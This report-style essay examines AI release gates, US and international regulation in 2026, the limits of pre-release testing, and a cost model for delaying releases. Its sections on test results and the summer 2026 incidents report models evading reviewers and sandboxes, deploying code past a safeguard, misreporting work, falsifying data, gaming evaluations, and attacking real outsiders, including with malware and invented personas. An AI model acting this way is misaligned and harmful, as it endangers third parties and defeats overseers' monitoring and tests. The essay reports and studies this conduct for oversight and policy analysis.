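The official policy, Executive Order 14409, was voluntary. According to the law firm King & Spalding, companies may offer a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. But in August, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it hadn't specified. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, announced a letter in which five Democratic senators demanded answers about the standards. On these accounts, the United States already had something like an approval gate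 for frontier models, but nobody outside the government knew its criteria.

### Promises and a blocked bill

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

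- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

An insurer or a bank would recognise this structure. It could help companies that have no internal audit. But the external auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility.

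On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The Senate never voted on the bill, so this doesn't show that a majority opposed it. Earlier in September, negotiators on a bipartisan bill had wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their talks had stalled by the 29th, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

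International promises have been no firmer. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

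### Rival proposals for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, when he announced Anthropic's own delay in training. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that breaks ranks can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from a law:

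1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They also disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
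3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators to examine its safety practices.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle is the most important for release gates, because it would let the government block training and internal deployment as well as sales. Most of the rules in force barely cover those earlier stages. Amodei would add export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights to keep China from catching up in the meantime.

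Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would make some models illegal whatever the tests found, whereas Amodei's plan would require an official to find a particular model too dangerous. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing products, and Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. The two sides are closer on AI self-improvement, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on it a priority for the next Congress.

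Some bills would give the government less power. According to King & Spalding, Warner's separate Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but the agency could not block the release or order fixes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers to publish frameworks and reports much like those in the state laws.

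### Whether a government could do it well

Critics doubt that governments know enough about AI to judge a frontier model, and the June order supports that doubt if Anthropic's account of it is right. But officials would only need to know enough to test a company's claims, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

The number of models is also manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers. If each releases six models a year and a team needs four weeks to test each one, testing would take 120 weeks of work a year, which three teams could handle. The teams would need to be good, with salaries that can compete with the companies', and more teams would be needed if they also had to test models before internal use.

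A deadline for the agency makes staffing even more important. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory government testing in which a developer may release its model if the testers run out of time. Under that rule, anyone who wanted to weaken the testing requirement could cut the agency's budget. Without a deadline, the same cut would keep every new model off the market. A compromise would be to let the developer release the model only to selected users until the late tests are finished, which would give both the company and the government a reason to hurry.

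Requiring approval may also favour incumbents. If an application costs $5 million, Anthropic could easily pay, but a small company might not be able to apply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that suit itself. He does have an interest in what the rules are, though his five principles would affect competition in different ways. Mandatory testing would burden newcomers more, while a limit on the pace of progress would constrain the leading companies most.

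The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took a very large amount of computing power to train. This protects start-ups, but a threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. A threshold based on what the model can do would be fairer, but someone would have to test each model to determine whether it met the threshold.

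The danger of political abuse is harder to dismiss after June. An administration that can block a model can also punish a company it dislikes or favour one that flatters it. In July, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) published a detailed answer in its summary of the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order that expires after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Each order would have to include its basis and what the company must do to get it lifted. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court.

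Most of this was missing in June, when Anthropic received no specific reasons for the order and no conditions for getting it lifted. But even a fair procedure takes time, and a Secretary's order could do real damage before a court struck it down, because 45 days is a large part of a lead that lasts only a few months. The bill would also do little about informal pressure, such as requests from officials, which a company can't easily appeal. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because of such a request.

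The remaining objection is that law moves too slowly for AI. Amodei, who wants legislation, concedes that early government action is at least a year behind the technology. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, the Senate had three AI bills in mid-September and no timetable for voting on them. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and promise to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

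Legislators can reduce the problem by leaving the details out of the statute. Congress could decide who has the power to stop a release, on what grounds and with what right of appeal, and let an agency revise the tests every few months. The FDA works in much the same way, and didn't need a new law for each type of AI device. The statute still needs to define the grounds carefully, because a court can't hold a company or an agency to an undefined term.

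Congress could also leave outsiders with less power than they have now. The Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes doing so unless the federal rules meet minimum conditions. If Congress replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a voluntary scheme, developers would no longer have to report incidents to either state.

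## Can tests before release find the dangers that matter?

An agency that can block a model and a developer's own safety board both have to base their decisions on test results. If tests find the serious dangers, release gates can work, because thresholds trigger in time and safety cases rest on evidence. If tests often miss those dangers, people need some other protection. Supporters of staged release would rely on small groups of real users and good monitoring, while people who want to ban superintelligence would rely on preventing anyone from building it. People who worry about the harm of delay can ask why patients or customers should wait a month for a test that finds so little.

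Developers' tests measure common, anticipated failures fairly well. In the summer of 2026, they missed several dangers that nobody had thought to look for, and some of these did damage while the tests were running.

### Why a clean result can mislead

Test cases may differ from real use. A clinic can test its booking assistant on two thousand old messages, but patients wrote those messages to a receptionist. They may write to a machine in fewer words, or leave out a symptom such as chest pain and just ask for the first free slot. Testing on the old messages won't show how the assistant handles these new ones.

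The same problem affects benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 test only for risks the designers had defined beforehand, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, and only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

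A test can also fail to bring out an ability the model has. Testers therefore switch off filters, supply tools and sometimes allow internet access, to see what a determined attacker could get from the model. These steps make the test more informative but also more dangerous to run.

Testing what a model will do is even harder than testing what it can do. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests for misalignment as still at an early stage. One success is enough to prove an ability, but to learn how a model tends to behave, a tester has to give it realistic opportunities to misbehave and count how often it takes them. If the model rarely misbehaves, the 3/*n* rule implies that the tester needs an impractical number of trials.

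Some tests measure something other than safety. A common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed reduce safety to a pass rate like this. Only 36 distinguish mild from severe harm, and only 14 of those give a good reason for where they draw the line.

One paper suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. In its example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Self-harm came up in about 0.05% of real conversations and sexual content in about 5.9%. The formula gives about one answered request per 100,000 conversations for self-harm (0.022 × 0.0005) and about 900 for sexual content (0.152 × 0.0593). (The paper prints 120 instead of 900, which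 doesn't follow from its own inputs.) In testing, the model was about seven times as likely to answer a sexual request as one about self-harm, but in use it would answer about 800 times as many. The formula doesn't account for severity, and one answer about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds of sexual ones.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort all of these measurements. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 99% of them, they will measure 0.02%, a hundredth of the real rate. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it may behave worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

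Models easily recognise many ordinary tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It classified nearly all of those from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of the real ones.

### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra found

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the model's alignment at length with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tests begin just after an obstacle has stopped the model, such as an automatic reviewer refusing a command or a system denying access. The model can give up or look for a permitted alternative, but it fails if it tries to get around the obstacle. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier, off-limits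 target nearby.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around the automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The office tasks gave the models ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, which could lead them to buy something without approval or send data to the wrong person. The figures in the last row are for models given written rules about when to ask the user first. Without those rules, Sol's rate was 18.8% and Astra's was 3.4%, so Astra depended much less on the rules.

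OpenAI also tested for deception. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for instance by reporting checks it had not done. When a search tool needed for a task was missing, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

These are large improvements, and OpenAI took some care to make them believable. It built the first two tests in the table after training Astra, so they can't have been part of its training. It ran the tests of restrictions without the product's outer safeguards, which might have hidden the model's own faults. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the chapter to stress that even if a test finds no failures, the model may be unreliable in other settings.

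AISI's results show why that caution was needed. Its researchers simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. AISI found no sabotage in a separate test where Astra assisted with AI safety research.

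OpenAI's planted target and AISI's exercise both test whether Astra will abandon a hard task to take a forbidden shortcut. The rate was zero in OpenAI's test and 12% in AISI's. Anyone deciding on release from OpenAI's test alone would have considered the problem solved. But the 12% may also be misleading, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behavior.

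Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained whom the false data would harm, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. But Apollo said that low rates like these were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

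Transformer took this to mean that Apollo's tests were "somewhat useless", and added that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it may recognise more tests than it mentions. "Somewhat useless" seems too strong. If Astra recognised half of the runs and behaved perfectly in those, but was otherwise as dishonest as Sol, it would have falsified data in about 18% of runs, not 0.17%. Awareness of being tested could explain the whole improvement only if Astra recognised nearly all the runs, including many where it didn't say so. Apollo's tests can't rule that out.

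OpenAI looked for a related behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This matters most when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Astra metagamed more than Sol in some tests and less in others. In the test with the planted target, much of Astra's metagaming was about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible. OpenAI suggests treating such results much like those of a test whose questions the model had already seen in training.

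### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

One way to make a test less recognisable is to build it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Researchers take a random sample of conversations that users had with the previous model, and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply.
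3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
4. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Researchers tested the forecasting method on four models, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

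OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For kinds of banned content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it had been using in its launch decisions, did so in 7 of 13, about as good as tossing a coin.

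The new method did less well when compared with a simple forecast that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simple forecast was closer for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replays were more useful where rates changed a lot, and were closer in eight of 11 such cases.

Williams and colleagues also report a forecast that was far too low. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator and pretend to have run a search in 1.7 of 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The consequences were trivial here, but a 21-fold error in a forecast of how often a model deletes files would matter a great deal.

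Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and Sol. Graders flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious, compared with 73 of Sol's. "Serious" meant that a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data or switching off a monitoring system. In one of its 34 cases, Astra changed a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. Graders assigned no response from either model to the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

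The drop is too large to be due to chance. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, so the replays were not fully convincing imitations of real use. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI regards the result as better evidence about how its own staff use the model than about how customers do.

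The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. It also replays only situations an earlier model encountered, usually one reply at a time. A more capable model will get longer and harder jobs, and the worst failures of 2026 developed over many hours of work on tasks that had no easy solution.

### What testing let through in the summer of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that models had attacked real outsiders during hacking tests. The three organizations had meant to measure how well the models could hack, and had given less thought to what a model would do if it couldn't solve the exercise and could reach the outside world.

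| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models reached the internet | They broke through the isolation | A misconfiguration left it open | AISI allowed it |
| What happened | Many agents worked together to break into Hugging Face | Four incidents, seven runs in all | Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Time until someone noticed the problem's extent | 68 days after the first unauthorised message | About seven months in one case | About three days |

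Some OpenAI models were supposed to work alone and offline, but they used a shared software store to leave each other messages and exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. In July, agents that were stuck on their exercises broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while looking for answers, and took a limited amount of private data. Most of these agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check required only before public release would not have applied to it.

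OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The exercises also made the behaviour worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer but carried on for days because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

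A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in July didn't know what it meant. They repaired the software store and let the tests resume. A security alert on 19 July led to the investigation. OpenAI has since added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, and delayed some training runs.

Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal model stopped after it identified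 its target as real, but in most reruns from that point it continued.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. It later concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that their surroundings were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 session and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model admitted possible harm more readily but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

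Anthropic's alignment tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which an automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models have therefore improved on this test, but the rates can't be used to predict how often a model would do this on the real internet.

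Anthropic had also discounted a weak warning from its tests. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised accepting that a task was impossible. The version without that practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so the tests couldn't show whether the decline was real. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the practice a mistake.

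The UK institute, AISI, had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The model invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. By then the public was already using Claude Fable 5, the same model with filters.

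Some of the instructions contained errors that made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs the model broke the limits even though it had everything it needed. AISI hadn't told the models to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

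Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has said it is in a simulation. By that standard, Astra's 12% should count against it. This seems right for a release decision, because a model that attacks whenever it believes nothing is real is safe only if it can tell a simulation from reality. Mythos 5 either could not do this or did not try very hard.

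The tests did produce the evidence in these incidents, so the incidents don't prove that testing doesn't work. In Anthropic's case, the evidence was in a transcript from January that nobody examined until August. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the incidents had different causes, but in all of them nobody was monitoring the models. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defends AISI's experiment as good science, but agrees that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

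Better monitoring would have shortened all three episodes, but it is less clear that it would have led anyone to predict them. Developers have now added tests that imitate each incident and should catch a repeat. However, these are tests for what Yu and colleagues call known risks, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

### What a trial in real use can show

The sepsis warning tool that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss came from Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) independently checked the tool against 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital over about ten months.

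Epic had reported that its tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without, so a coin toss would score 0.5. In Michigan the tool scored 0.63. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases and raised an alarm for 18% of all patients, most of whom never developed sepsis.

The researchers also counted the patients with sepsis whom the tool identified and doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. There were only 183, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Catching cases that doctors miss is the main reason to buy a warning system, but a developer's accuracy score doesn't measure this. The researchers found the problem using less than a year of records, and any large hospital could have done the same before switching the alarms on.

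Wong and colleagues studied records, so they couldn't show whether patients did better with the tool or without it. That takes a trial that assigns patients at random. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of one in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet. About 106,000 Swedish women had their breast X-rays read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

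| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown 44% less reading work for radiologists. The second row, cancers that the screening may have missed, matters most to patients. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but each group had only roughly 80 to 90 of them, so the difference could be chance. Even a trial of this size could therefore show only that AI was no worse in this respect.

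A benchmark of old X-rays could have measured how well the software recognises known cancers, but not whether radiologists would become careless when the software gave a low score, or ignore its marks after too many false ones. It also could not have revealed cancers that everyone had missed. Those are discovered only when women fall ill later, so the researchers had to follow the women for two years to count them. The full results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined in April 2021.

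By the time a trial of that length ended, nobody would still be using the frontier model it tested. Such a trial is suitable for a narrow tool that stays the same for years, and for harms that happen often enough to be counted.

Most products fall between these cases, and a shorter trial can still show what a benchmark can't. For three months, the clinic could let its booking assistant answer messages on half the days, chosen at random. The assistant would handle about 15,000 messages, enough to measure how long patients wait, how many give up and how often the receptionists have to correct a booking. About 30 emergencies would fall on those days, too few to detect a rare miss. The clinic should still run the assistant in the background first.

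## How much safety does a delay buy?

The clinic would learn a good deal about its booking assistant from a three-month trial, but patients would still be waiting in the telephone queue on half of those days. Postponing a release means weighing what the extra time will fix against the harm the delay will do. A small model shows which facts that balance depends on. Its numbers are invented for illustration, so nobody should use it to set a release date.

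### A model of the best wait

Suppose that releasing a system today has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*. The team works on the danger and lowers the probability at a rate *k* per week, so after *t* weeks it is *p*e⁻ᵏᵗ. Each week of waiting costs *b* in lost sales and in benefits that users go without. A share *s* of the harm would happen anyway, because rivals will release similar systems. The cost that depends on the team's decision is then

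*pL*(1 − *s*)e⁻ᵏᵗ + *bt*

Another week is worth waiting if it removes more expected harm than it costs. The weekly gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals *b* when

*t* = (1/*k*) ln(*kpL*(1 − *s*)/*b*)

This is the best wait. If the result is negative, the team should release now.

The table's base case assumes a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss, safety work that lowers the remaining risk at a continuous rate of 20% a week, a waiting cost of $10 million a week, and no rivals. The expected loss is $200 million. At first the work reduces it by $40 million a week, four times the weekly cost of waiting. This benefit shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the weekly cost after ln(4)/0.2, or about seven weeks, which is the best length of delay. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

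| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.9 weeks | 0.5% |
| Half the harm would happen anyway (*s* = 0.5) | 3.5 weeks | 1% |
| The work goes half as fast (*k* = 0.1) | 6.9 weeks | 1% |
| The work goes a fifth as fast (*k* = 0.04) | None | 2% |
| The work goes five times as fast (*k* = 1) | 3.0 weeks | 0.1% |

Two of these teams wait equally long, but one releases a system twice as dangerous as the other's. The team that waits only three weeks releases the safest system. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of how much safety it adds, which depends on the work done in that time. If the first team did no safety work during its seven weeks, the delay would still cost about $70 million, and the expected harm would remain at $200 million. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, he added the same condition, that "we must make wise use of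 the time we gain".

Rivals reduce how long a developer can usefully delay a release, but in this example they make delay pointless only if at least three quarters of the harm would happen despite it.

When safety research progresses slowly, the size of the possible loss can determine whether a team should delay release. At *k* = 0.04, the team should release now if the loss is $10 billion. If the loss is $10 trillion and everything else stays the same, it should wait 167 weeks, or more than three years. People who agree that progress is slow can therefore disagree about whether to delay for years or not at all, because some expect a catastrophe and others expect ordinary accidents.

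### What the model leaves out

The model treats every loss as a sum of money to weigh against sales. However, a company can end a delay at any time, but it can never recall published weights or reverse deaths. If it expects to know more next month, waiting lets it decide then whether to release. This is a reason to wait longer than the formula gives, especially for open weights.

It also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people. If the company had to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the first week of work would save it $4 million and cost it $10 million. It would therefore release immediately, even though people as a whole would be better off if it waited seven weeks. A cautious company can also wait too long if it ignores the patients who go without its product.

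Finally, the model assumes that work can only lower the risk, but a team may discover that the danger is larger than it thought, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If testers find that the probability is 10% instead of 2%, the best choice is to wait 15 weeks from that day. A team that has promised customers a release date will find it hard to wait that long.

Nobody knows *p* or *k* for a frontier model. For a real delay, one can at least ask what the developer fixed, how anyone could tell that the fix worked, and what was lost by waiting.

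### GPT-4's months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tried to make it produce dangerous answers, and OpenAI trained it further not to give them. OpenAI reported that the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for banned content.

That is a real improvement, but GPT-3.5 was an older model. Measuring the effect of the seven-month delay would require the same figure for GPT-4 as it stood in August. The delay was also only partial, because OpenAI's staff were already using the model and, as Microsoft disclosed on launch day, its Bing search assistant had been running on an early version for five weeks.

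OpenAI probably lost little by waiting. No competitor had released a comparable model, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in the meantime, so it still had plenty of customers. In the model's terms, *b* and *s* were both low. Few frontier developers have been able to count on those conditions since.

### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 came earlier in a model's life and under more pressure. OpenAI's August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

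On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward) on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

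During the two weeks, OpenAI secured its research systems, staged attacks on them, and expanded its monitoring. Its new tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. The automatic pause is probably more valuable than the alert, because the tests had continued after staff noticed trouble in May.

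Around the start of September, Anthropic said that it, too, had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and calls a human. Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that less than two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause may well have been under way at the time.

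Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing, and he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His complaint about prevention was fair for OpenAI at that point, since a fast agent can do damage during the half hour that an alarm may take to sound.

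OpenAI's next pause dealt with prevention more directly. On 23 October, the company announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it had barred internet access from frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment and then had its strongest models try to break out of it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

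This is the best evidence that any of the 2026 pauses improved safety. The agents in the summer incident had also sent each other messages and reached the internet, so OpenAI was testing for the failure that had happened. It found weaknesses that an attacker or a future model could have used. The results can't show how many weaknesses remain. A model stronger than the ones doing the testing might find more, so OpenAI will have to repeat the tests with each new generation of models.

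The losses from the pauses are harder to estimate. Neither company lost its existing customers, and researchers who couldn't train a large model could prepare the next experiment instead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after news of the slowdown, but without knowing the original release date, outsiders can't tell how many of those days the slowdown added. The benefits are also hard to estimate, because a company could have improved its monitoring without stopping anything. The case for stopping is strongest when training itself endangers people outside the company, as it did here. Even an idle week then prevents some harm while it lasts. The simple model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that all the danger comes after release.

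### The decisions Amodei listed in October

On 21 October, Dario Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had criticised Anthropic over a leaked proposal for an AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

Several of Anthropic's steps did not involve delaying a release. The company had turned away firms under Chinese control and had played a part in California's SB 53. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic's biology filters are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. Amodei also said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Unlike a delay, a strict filter lets the developer sell its model on the first day, but it annoys customers for as long as it stays on.

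The clearest delay on the list kept Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. It does well on all three questions, since it gave Anthropic time to build and test its cyber classifiers in exchange for part of its lead. Repairs by Anthropic's partners also reduced the damage attackers could do later, whichever model they used.

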